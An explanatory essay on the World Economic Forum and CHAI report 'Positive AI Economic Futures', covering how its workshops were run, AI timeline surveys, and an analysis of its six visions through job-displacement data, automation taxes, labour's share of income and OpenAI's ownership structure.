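# Positive AI Economic Futures: the World Economic Forum and CHAI report of 2021

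## The question the report asked and how its makers went about answering it

The World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* is about the kind of economy people should want if machines become able to do nearly everything that people now do for a living. The Forum, a Geneva-based organisation best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos, published the report on 22 November 2021 with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The report draws on workshops and interviews with more than 150 people. At its core are six visions of a desirable economy, which are goals with policies attached rather than forecasts.

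Russell and Susskind (2021), who led the report, summarised it in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*. They wrote that there was no consensus on which future to target, perhaps because hardly anyone was discussing what would be desirable. Most public argument about AI and work is instead about how many jobs will go and how soon. They warned that if the technology arrived without a consensus, it could overwhelm people and the opportunity would be wasted.

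### The people and the money

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who directs CHAI, had the idea for the project. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook most students of the field use, and wrote *Human Compatible*, about keeping control of machines that are more capable than people. He also sat on the Forum's Global AI Council, whose members come from government, companies, civil society and universities. Russell launched the project under the Council in April 2020 with a fellow member, Charles-Edouard Bouée, a senior adviser at the management consultancy Roland Berger. The firm became a partner in the publication, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and Russell led the report jointly with Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist.

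The Forum's page names only UC Berkeley as the author. Catenacci's (2022) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *Positive AI Economic Futures*, lists seven contributors: Hendrik Abel, Sebastian Haag, Caroline Jeanmaire, Stuart Russell, Conor Sanchez, Daniel Susskind and Risto Uuk.

Some of the money for the nineteen-month exercise came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. It recommended up to $50,000 to the Forum for a workshop that the Council would host and CHAI would help to design. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, although the stated purpose was to develop economic policy recommendations that could lead to future prosperity.

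### The premise

In October 2020, while the workshops were under way, Russell and Bouée set out everyone's starting hypothesis in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?* The hypothesis was that AI systems will eventually be able to do the great majority of what people now call work, including all routine physical and mental labour. The report also uses a stricter notion, high-level machine intelligence, which Catenacci, using the wording of the survey literature, defines as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

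The two formulations leave different work for people, and this matters for the visions. If machines do the great majority of work, some ordinary work remains, and an economy might be built around it. But if machines do every task better and more cheaply, the only paid work left is work that customers specifically want a person to do.

Economists say that a technology substitutes for workers when it replaces them and complements them when it raises the value of their work. Both happen at once, and for most of the industrial era workers have gained on balance. Russell gave the usual explanation in an interview for a World Economic Forum podcast. A machine that does a job more cheaply makes society richer, richer people buy more of everything else, and the displaced workers move to jobs that machines cannot yet do. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes used the term "technological unemployment" for what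 happens when machines replace labour faster than people find new uses for it.

Russell thinks that the reassuring story fails in the extreme case. He asked his interviewers to suppose that technology could make a twin of every person on Earth, more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He says that nobody would keep their job, and he concludes that something must be wrong with the supposed mathematical proof that technological unemployment cannot happen. His argument depends heavily on the twins being free. Doubling the population does not normally leave half of it unemployed, because the newcomers want wages and spend them, but free twins undercut any wage. The thought experiment is therefore strongest where machines are both fully capable and very cheap, as the definition of high-level machine intelligence stipulates, and less informative about the long period before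 that point.

Income was only part of the worry. Russell and Bouée wrote that even optimistic economists foresee a future in which living standards are high but few people have a role that others value, a life rather like that of passengers on a cruise ship.

### How far off: the survey, and where timelines stand now

Russell and Susskind relied on one survey for a date. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Some respondents named the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others gave the chance of its arriving within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.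 The average reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. Russell and Susskind call this figure a median estimate among leading computer scientists, but it is the point at which the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. Forecasts also varied widely. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected the milestone in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

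A separate subset of respondents was asked about jobs instead of tasks, specifically when it would be possible to build machines that carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average curve reached 50% only after 122 years, in 2138. That is odd, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better should already be able to do every job better.

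Russell and Susskind tell their readers that the survey revealed "considerable disagreement", with some researchers expecting the technology much sooner and others far later, if at all, but they do not mention the 122 years. Neither does Catenacci, nor *Positive AI Futures And How To Get There*, a news item in The Innovator from the week of publication that quotes the report directly. The gap therefore seems to have played no part in the case presented to the public. This is awkward for a project about the future of work, because the question about occupations was closer to its subject.

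2138 was not necessarily the better estimate. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, the 50% date for all tasks had moved from 2060 in the previous year's survey to 2047, and the date for all occupations had moved from 2164 to 2116. A gap of about 70 years remained. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why, but they offer some possible explanations. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through examples may make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, though the question asked only about feasibility. Even within the tasks question, people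 asked for a year gave a 50% date 17 years away, while people asked for a probability gave one 34 years away. Answers this sensitive to wording are decent evidence that many researchers took the prospect seriously, but they are close to useless as a timetable.

They are also out of date. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks AI models complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. These are largely software tasks, so the trend is little direct evidence about nursing or plumbing. Forecasts from the same month still differ by more than a decade. Shane Legg, a co-founder of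 Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of what Legg calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040. The forecasts differ partly because a minimal AGI need not be able to do every job. But even Erdil's date is two decades earlier than the one in Russell and Susskind's article.

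Expectations about the economy have moved much less. The 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compared the forecasts of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but expected the American economy to grow just 2.5% a year and labour force participation to decline slightly, as it would anyway with an ageing population.

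Russell's argument did not depend on a date. In the podcast he put the experts' median at around 2045, well before the survey's 2061, and added that he was more conservative because he thought the problem was harder than most people supposed. He also doubted that there would be a single day of arrival. Each advance widens the range of tasks that machines can do. He suggested that better machine vision alone could affect 500 million jobs, and language understanding another 500 million. On that view, preparation has to start long before the end point.

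### From a dinner at Davos to a series of workshops

Russell traces the project to a dinner on the "new digital economy" at his first Davos meeting, in 2015. The economists there, including several Nobel laureates, stood up one by one and said they would rather talk about AI and technological unemployment, which they considered the biggest economic problem in the world. Russell was less impressed by their proposed solutions. He recalls a suggestion of private unemployment insurance, which he comments on sarcastically in the podcast.

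In 2019 Russell took a proposal to Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led the Forum's work on AI. He wanted to bring economists and science fiction writers together to get "imagination tempered by real economic understanding". In his view, science fiction contains worlds that look desirable but would not work as economies. Economists can see how people in such a world would change their behavior and make it unstable, but they rarely invent anything themselves. They talk about adjusting the existing economy, for example by raising a tax or lowering an interest rate.

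The pandemic forced the first workshop online. According to CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop*, Russell and Jeanmaire, who was then CHAI's director of strategic research and partnerships, ran it with the Global AI Council for AI specialists, economists and science fiction authors. More workshops followed, and then interviews with 14 leading economists about the opportunities and difficulties of a more automated world.

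The participants took the premise as given and first asked what world they would want their own children to live in, before any question of how likely it was. They then asked what economic arrangements such a world would need and whether people's incentives would sustain or undermine it. Finally, they worked back from that world to what it implied for present policy. Planners call this approach backcasting. RAND (2025), in the proceedings of a June 2024 workshop on AI that combined backcasting with lessons from history, describes the method as explicitly normative, unlike forecasting.

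In the podcast, Russell takes one example through the whole sequence. He imagines an economy in which people earn their living by helping one another live well, as tutors, carers, coaches and companions. Humans have a natural advantage in this work because they know from experience what it is like to lose a parent or hit a thumb with a hammer. The economic objection is that much of it pays badly. Parents who care more about their children than about any chief executive still pay a babysitter perhaps $5 an hour, but pay an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000 an hour to mend a broken leg. Russell's explanation is that the surgeon knows how to do the job, while nobody has comparable knowledge of how to make another person's life better. He therefore proposes redirecting science and education toward acquiring that knowledge, and starting early because it will take a long time. His explanation is open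 to challenge, since scarcity and licensing also raise surgeons' pay, and many skilled care workers earn little. But the example shows how the method, unlike a tax proposal, can turn a vague hope about human warmth into a claim about research budgets.

The economic test consisted of expert judgement in discussion, and a vision did not have to pass it to be kept. Russell and Susskind say that none of the six visions is unambiguously achievable or desirable, and that some of them conflict. The economists' contribution seems to have gone mainly into the list of challenges that accompanies each vision.

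The organisers had also settled part of the answer beforehand. In their October 2020 article, Russell and Bouée wrote that in a desirable economy people would keep valuable and meaningful roles, inequality would be as low as possible, and humans would flourish within planetary limits. They included full employment among the outcomes to steer toward, although their premise makes it the hardest to secure. Some workshop participants did not want full employment. One camp was content to see traditional work end and mostly favoured a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, while the opposing camp saw UBI as an admission of failure.

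### Who was in the room

The participants the organisers publicised match the original pairing of science fiction writers and economists. The writers were Madeline Ashby, who also works in strategic foresight, and Ken Liu, a Hugo Award winner. The economists were Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Anna Salomons of Utrecht University. The Innovator also names Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Andrew McAfee of MIT, and credits them and Russell with compiling the report. Neither Brynjolfsson nor McAfee is among Catenacci's seven contributors, so they more probably took part as experts.

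All six people named work in North America or Europe, although Russell and Bouée had called for many voices from around the world. Six people out of more than 150 are too few to show much about the rest. The organisers mention AI specialists, economists, authors and policymakers, and the Forum calls the participants "thought leaders". Nobody mentions trade unionists or people from the occupations under discussion. To explain what is at stake, Russell cites the three or four million people who pick goods in warehouses and the world's 25 million taxi drivers. The published accounts contain no record of any of them joining a workshop. Their absence would matter because the method starts from the world participants want for their children, and a warehouse worker may well want a different world from a professor.

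To reach a wider public, the organisers planned a short film contest alongside the workshops. Russell and Bouée announced in October 2020 that it was being organised by the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions for technical breakthroughs. Entrants from anywhere in the world would portray a future economy and the hopes and fears of people living in it. Russell and Bouée said that imagination would take its full power in this part of the project. A year later, Russell and Susskind's article on the finished report did not mention the contest, and no winners seem to have been announced. In 2026 XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* introduced a $3.5 million competition for hopeful science fiction films as the first time the foundation had applied its model to storytelling, which suggests that the earlier contest was never completed, or at least that the foundation does not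 count it. Fortune (2026) presented the new prize as an attempt by XPRIZE's founder, Peter Diamandis, to counter the genre's tendency towards dystopia.

A similar idea resurfaced in Geneva. Festhome's *Vision of Future of Work* (2023), a call for entries on a film festival platform, invited short films about AI and work, with a deadline of 30 June 2023. The Geneva Graduate Institute advertised a workshop where the submissions would be screened and Russell would speak. Neither notice links the event to the 2020 contest.

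### Six sketches

Worldbuilding, a term from fiction, means describing an imagined society in enough detail to check whether its parts fit together. Russell's complaint about appealing worlds that fail as economies is about worldbuilding, and the workshops tried to do it with economists present. The resulting visions are much less detailed than a novelist's world. The Innovator describes each vision it covers under three headings (the vision itself, what it would take and the challenges), and the vision itself never runs to more than three sentences. A reader might learn that the gains from AI are widely shared and that a global tax regime might help, but not who collects the tax or what an ordinary week is like for someone who lives there. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, which had a prize purse of up to $100,000, called for detailed roadmaps to a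 plausible future with strong AI.

The report's brevity is useful for ministers and executives and makes its six visions easy to compare, but it leaves much of the checking to the reader. In three of the visions (flexible labour markets, human-centric AI and fulfilling jobs), people still earn their living by working. The other three (shared economic prosperity, realigned companies, and civic empowerment and human flourishing) are more about who holds the wealth and power that machines create and what people do with their time.

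## Three visions in which people still work for pay

### Flexible labour markets

The vision of flexible labour markets departs least from economic history. In it, machines take over existing jobs, people move into occupations that do not exist yet, and governments support them with education, retraining and stronger safety nets. There is good precedent for the new occupations. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

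That change took most of a lifetime, however. According to Catenacci, the vision's main difficulty is that the people most likely to lose their jobs are often the least well placed to take new opportunities. The proposed remedy is for people to retrain later in life as intensively as they studied when young, with a better safety net to support them. The Innovator adds that more education may not be enough to solve persistent unemployment. Russell was also doubtful, saying in the World Economic Forum podcast that the world does not need 2.5 billion data scientists, and perhaps not even 2.5 million. It does need more people to care for the elderly, but it is hard to turn someone who has driven a truck for 25 years into a carer, and they may have no inclination for the work.

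The vision is failing if new jobs appear but displaced people end up in worse jobs. Call centres are an early test. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight straight quarters. Better-paid office work is still growing in the middle-income countries the firm studied, but few former call centre workers get those jobs. Of those who change jobs, 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

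The cause of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. It coincided with the spread of chatbots, but Rogelberg reported in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) that overseas call centre employment was still growing fast. Whatever the cause, the figures on where people go matter. They probably make the situation look better than it is, since they include people who left by choice and omit anyone who found no other job. But most of the workers they describe had to manage by themselves, so the figures show how much a retraining programme would have to achieve, not that one would fail. As *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, published by AI Frontiers, argues, there will be other jobs, but the question is whether they will be accessible or desirable.

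People dispute how many workers AI has displaced so far. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American outplacement firm, tracks the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up 71% from October. According to the firm's figures, as reported in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, and 142,393 between January and November, which was 21% of all cuts in that period. Consumer goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI, as Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) noted. But total announced cuts from January to November were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, and unemployment was 4.1% in October. The American economy added 165,000 jobs in October alone, more than the eleven-month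 total of cuts attributed to AI. According to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026), about 70,000 of those jobs were in professional and business services, a sector where one might have expected AI to displace workers early.

An employer's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause, since blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming poor sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) compared an earlier count with labour data that did not support it. Layoff counts can also understate AI's effect. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that the effect may be showing up as slower hiring. That would be particularly bad for this vision, because retraining is of little use to people whom nobody will hire. Together, the national figures do not show mass displacement. The call centre figures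 are more worrying, though they cover only one industry.

### Human-centric AI

In the human-centric vision, society decides against excessive automation. Companies and researchers choose to develop technologies that increase the demand for workers, and governments offer incentives to do so and tax automation where necessary.

Automation can be excessive even though a firm normally automates only when that is cheaper, because what is cheaper for the firm depends partly on taxes. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the effective American tax rate on labour is between 25.5% and 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax reforms of 2017. About half of the decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms write off their investments sooner.

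Suppose that a worker costs 100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs 110. Brown, in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management about the same research, gives average tax rates of 25% on labour and 5% on capital. At those rates the firm pays 125 for the worker or 115.5 for the machine. It automates and saves 9.5, although the machine uses 10 more in resources. Other taxes would reverse the decision:

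| Taxes | Worker | Machine | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on labour, 5% on equipment | 125 | 115.5 | Machine |
| 25% on both | 125 | 137.5 | Worker |
| 18.22% on labour, 26.65% on equipment | 118.2 | 139.3 | Worker |
| 25% and 5%, plus a 10.15% automation tax | 125 | 127.2 | Worker |

The example is simplified, because in the economists' model the capital tax falls on the return after depreciation, not on the machine's whole cost. The third row uses the rates that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate to be best, which would raise employment by 4.02%. The fourth uses the automation tax they would add if the other rates could not change, which would raise employment by 1.14%. This tax would apply only to machines used in tasks where people have a comparative advantage, so it would not discourage investment in work that machines already do well. They reason that a firm on the verge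 of automating a task is almost indifferent between the worker and the machine, so if it keeps the worker, society loses very little productivity and gains a job when taxes have pushed employment too low.

The direction of this result is more certain than the numbers. When Brookings summarised the conference draft in 2020, the ideal rates were 9% on labour and 22% on capital, and the gain in employment was 6.5%. By publication the ideal labour tax had doubled. Critics also dispute the premise. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that the argument ignores the other productive work supermarket staff can do once self-checkout machines free them from the tills. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), questions whether capital is undertaxed and warns that taxing AI heavily would send its development abroad. That warning is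 much stronger against the near-100% rates Michel considers than against a 10% tax.

Another argument for an automation tax would hold even if the tax code were neutral. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms whose workers are also customers. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, *s*. The lost wages reduce spending in the industry by *ℓ*, but with *N* equal competitors, only *ℓ/N* falls on the firm itself. If the difficulty of automating each further task rises at a rate *k*, the firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k* of its tasks, whereas the firms' joint profits would be highest at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

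In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income in the industry. For a wage of 100, a firm that automates saves 70 and reduces demand in the industry by 35. A firm with very many competitors ignores nearly all of that lost demand and automates twice as much as would be best for the firms together. Retraining reduces this excess automation because people who recover more of their income spend more, but some excess remains unless they recover all of it. Of the six policies examined, only the automation tax eliminates it. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has yet measured the excess in practice.

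A tax on automation has to distinguish automation from other technology. The Innovator lists this among the vision's difficulties, because it is hard to tell during development whether a technology will complement workers or replace them. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to enhance jobs and prepare for future transformation* offers some criteria, such as how much demand grows when prices fall and whether the affected workers are already well off. Its example of a helpful technology is an augmented reality device that guides less-skilled workers through complex tasks step by step. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe almost the same device as a threat. In their hypothetical case, a camera on a hard hat lets anyone with a screwdriver maintain an aircraft, and certified mechanics lose the scarcity their wages depend on. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the device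 helps newcomers and hurts experts, and a tax official would have to decide which effect matters more.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson avoid some of this trouble with a stricter test. They sort technologies into five kinds and call only one unambiguously good for workers: technology that creates new tasks requiring new expertise, as fibre optics did for electricians. They suggest nine policy directions, most of which do not depend on classifying each invention. They would tax labour and equipment equally and use public purchasing to steer technology in health care and education. Government insurance programmes, which pay 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill, could favour tools that extend what nurses can do. Their other proposals include prize competitions, tougher antitrust enforcement, looser occupational licensing, and legal protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train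 AI.

If the vision were failing, labour's share of income would keep falling with little productivity growth. In American nonfarm business, that share fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think most investment is still going into automation, though they concede that no authoritative estimate exists.

### Fulfilling jobs

The fulfilling jobs vision is about the quality of the work that remains. Machines do unsafe or boring work, and people do work that is more flexible and involves more contact with others. Russell and Susskind propose stronger unions and more worker involvement on company boards. According to Catenacci, the difficulty is that AI could make jobs worse through aggressive production targets and more surveillance.

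Some employers already use it that way. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe how the call centre company Teleperformance began using AI to analyse video from employees' homes in Colombia. The system logs people as idle if they do not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers a screenshot if it detects someone eating at their desk. They also compare two apps they guess are technically very similar. Empowerment Companion advises cleaners on tasks such as removing a grease stain and uses computer vision to check the result. Amazon Flex hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They think the difference lies in the intention behind the apps, and they do not know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion for control.

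If so much depends on intention, it makes sense to change who decides, as unions and board seats for workers do. Their weakness is that workers' bargaining power comes from the employer's need for them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson point out that managers in conflict with a union may automate to rely less on its members, so giving workers more say could speed up the loss of the jobs it is meant to improve. An early sign of failure would be closer monitoring and less freedom for workers to set their own pace in the remaining jobs, even if wages held up.

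Many of the better jobs would be in interpersonal services such as therapy, tutoring, life coaching and community-building. Russell expects these jobs to pay properly only once people know more about how to improve one another's lives. He has in mind a science of, for example, how to educate a particular child given that child's personality and traits. Schools would also have to change, because they now prepare people for economic functions and teach little about how to live, in Keynes's phrase, "wisely and agreeably and well".

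Knowledge alone would not raise pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that expertise must be both useful and scarce to command a high wage. They compare American crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both keep people safe, but a crossing guard needs a few days of training at most. If millions of displaced workers trained as coaches and tutors, their expertise would be less scarce, and pay would fall unless demand grew at least as fast as supply. Russell observes that executive coaches do relatively well because their clients are rich people and corporations. The new science could also help machines compete with coaches and tutors, because companies could train machines on the same knowledge that universities teach students.

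### If machines are better and cheaper at everything

All three visions assume that someone will still pay for human work. Russell's thought experiment, in which every worker has a twin who works for nothing, is meant to show that this could stop being true. There are four main replies to it.

Economists most often answer with compensating demand, the idea that a richer society creates jobs elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* develops a version in which falling prices and the remaining bottlenecks in production can leave workers better off. This explains the past well, and perhaps the next stretch of automation, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that lost wages can reduce demand in the meantime. But a bottleneck is something that machines do not do well. Once machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, they also meet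 the new demand, and the argument fails. The flexible labour markets vision depends almost entirely on this argument.

Comparative advantage could keep people employed even if machines were better at everything, as long as there were not enough machines to do all the work. It can then make economic sense to reserve machines for what they do best and leave the rest to people. This protects employment better than it protects wages. If a machine costs $2 an hour to run and does in one hour what a person does in four, no employer will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour for the same work. With unlimited free twins, employers would have no reason to pay even that. Russell uses the term differently when he says that humans have a comparative advantage in empathy. He means that people are better at such work, which the strict premise rules out.

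Russell and Susskind write of services that only humans can provide or that customers prefer humans to provide. Under the strict premise, only the second kind remains, because a machine cannot make it true that a person did the work. Some parents will want a human teacher however good the alternative is. Nobody knows how many jobs such preferences would support, and the customers would need an income from somewhere. The fulfilling jobs vision could therefore be partly realized, though probably for fewer people than its supporters hope.

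Finally, a society can decide not to automate certain work, however much machines improve, but the decision becomes more expensive as they do. In the tax example, the machine cost 110 and a small correction was enough to save the job. If the machine cost 10, the tax on it would have to exceed 1,150% before the firm preferred a worker at 125, and society would give up 90 in resources for every job it kept. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's argument would no longer apply, because it relies on the lost productivity being small. Michel's warning about development moving abroad would also carry more weight, since a country that chose not to automate would be competing with others that had automated.

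Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson do not expect to face that choice soon. They regard artificial general intelligence as distant and argue that most expert work needs human judgement because AI is too unreliable to act alone. They wrote that in February 2026, and the length of task that models can complete has grown rapidly since then, which makes their assumption less safe. The case for human-centric AI is strongest while machines are only slightly cheaper than people. After that, keeping people in work would mean accepting a poorer society, and voters would have to value jobs enough to keep doing so.

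## Three visions about sharing wealth, power and free time

### Shared economic prosperity

In the vision of shared economic prosperity, AI has made the world economy ten times larger and people everywhere share the gains. The proposed policies are a global tax regime, better unemployment insurance and, according to The Innovator, international institutions with the power to distribute the benefits. The main fear is that human skills will lose so much value that, as Catenacci writes, a few billionaires end up owning all the significant assets.

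Neither Russell and Susskind nor the published summaries give a date for the tenfold economy or explain where the number comes from. Russell derives it in *If We Succeed* (2022), where he imagines giving everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States, a level he admits is somewhat arbitrary. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, or roughly $95,000 per person. The extra $674 trillion a year, continued forever and discounted at 5%, has a present value of $13.5 quadrillion, or about half that if the technology takes 20 years to phase in.

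The tenfold figure is therefore the output needed to make everyone comfortable, not a forecast of what AI will produce. Russell calculated it by assuming that everyone gets the same living standard, but an economy could produce the same total with almost any distribution.

How long tenfold growth takes depends on the growth rate *g*, and the number of years is ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*). Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, collects some forecasts that show how far apart the experts are:

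| Annual growth | Years to grow tenfold | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78 | Roughly the recent world average |
| 3.1% | 75 | The same, plus the 0.1 points Acemoglu expects from AI over the next few years |
| 5.3% | 45 | Needed to match the 45 years in the survey of AI researchers |
| 7% | 34 | ARK Invest, an investment manager, which calls this rate plausible |
| 8% | 30 | Needed to get there in about a generation |
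| 20% | 13 | Epoch AI, a research group, which thinks growth could exceed this under certain conditions |

The 45-year row makes the vision look easier to achieve, because the survey's 45 years are the time until the machines arrive, and most of the growth would presumably come afterwards. Russell notes that the last tenfold rise in output per head took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, or 1.2% a year. He expects the next to be easier because it needs no further revolutionary inventions. General-purpose AI would apply existing technology more effectively and at greater scale, without large numbers of specialists and subcontractors.

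Russell specifies that the higher living standard must be sustainable. An economy ten times larger would have to cut its environmental damage per dollar of output by 90% to keep total damage at its current level. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developing advanced AI within an economic system based on growth is likely to increase social and environmental risks.

Even if the growth arrives, most people might not benefit. Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers earn 56, in line with labour's share in American nonfarm business in 2017, and owners of capital receive 44. Output then grows to 1,000 while labour's share falls to 5.6%. Workers still earn 56, and owners receive 944. Average income has risen tenfold, but people who live on wages have gained nothing. Few of them would own enough capital to make up the difference. The bottom half of American households hold less than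 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%, according to a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. If returns were proportional to wealth, the bottom half would get at most about 28 of the 944.

Russell has sometimes suggested that this would hardly matter. In his lecture slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he compares fighting for a bigger share of wealth to fighting over who has more digital copies of the newspaper. The comparison works for things that cost nothing to copy. He is more cautious in the 2022 essay, writing that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials could become relatively more expensive, and that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology.

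Unemployment insurance looks like the weakest of the proposed policies. It works when a minority of workers are temporarily out of a job and the rest pay the premiums, so it would fail if most people lost their jobs for good. Taxes have a similar problem. The economist Anton Korinek, in a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*, points out that the entire tax system is based on the assumption that labour income exists. Governments would have to tax capital instead, and capital can move, which is the reason for wanting a global regime. The precedent for this is mixed. More than 130 countries agreed in October 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups, which include most of the leading AI companies, from its main provisions.

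An alternative is to spread ownership before the wealth arrives. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* calls this predistribution and traces it to the "property-owning democracy" of the economist James Meade and the philosopher John Rawls, in which most citizens hold some productive capital. Shared ownership would be harder to reverse than a benefit, because a government can cut a payment in one budget more easily than it can confiscate shares.

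If median income stagnated while output per head grew fast, the vision would be failing. Wages alone could show this too late, because Korinek expects them to rise with automation up to some threshold and then collapse suddenly. The share of wealth held by the bottom half would be a better early indicator.

### Realigned companies

In this vision, large companies develop AI that benefits humanity without holding excessive economic or political power. Catenacci adds that the technology would strengthen democracies and improve online information. The proposed policies are new corporate ownership structures and updated antitrust law. The vision is hard to achieve because of what economists call superstar effects. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a company with a slightly better product can serve nearly the whole market and use its profits to fund the next improvement.

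OpenAI is a good test of the ownership half because it has tried several structures. It began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI replaced that arrangement in October 2025. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit company. The foundation holds shares worth about $130 billion and will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025) and keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

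Those figures imply a company worth about $500 billion, of which the foundation owned about 26%. The result is mixed by the vision's standard. A charity controls one of the world's most important AI companies, which is unusual and could matter a great deal if the charity overrules the company's commercial interest. But other shareholders get nearly three quarters of the financial gains, and their returns are no longer capped. And although $130 billion makes the foundation one of the richest charities ever, dividing it among everyone on Earth would give each person a single payment of about $16.

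The structure also does nothing to limit OpenAI's power. The foundation gets richer as the company becomes more valuable, and one way the company can become more valuable is by dominating the market. Antitrust enforcement would have to come from outside, and if it worked, it would reduce the foundation's wealth. The agreement did help competition modestly by ending Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

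OpenAI proposed broader changes in April 2026. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that incremental policy changes will not be enough as superintelligence approaches and offers ideas to "expand opportunity, share prosperity, and build resilient institutions". These include a public wealth fund, dividends paid directly to citizens, a four-day week and safety nets that start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI also proposes more tax on capital gains at the top, on returns driven by AI and on automated labour, according to Business Chief's *Why OpenAI thinks AI Investment Could Reshape the Economy*.

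The wealth fund is the most interesting of these because it is a form of predistribution, in which the state would hold assets for everyone and pay out the returns. The difficulty is how large the fund would have to be. Paying $1,000 a month to some 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. At a 4% return, that would take a fund of about $80 trillion, or 160 times what OpenAI was worth in October 2025. At the same return, a fund that owned all of OpenAI would pay each adult about $75 a year. A fund could start small and grow with the industry, but it could not replace wages unless the public owned a large part of the economy or the economy grew much larger.

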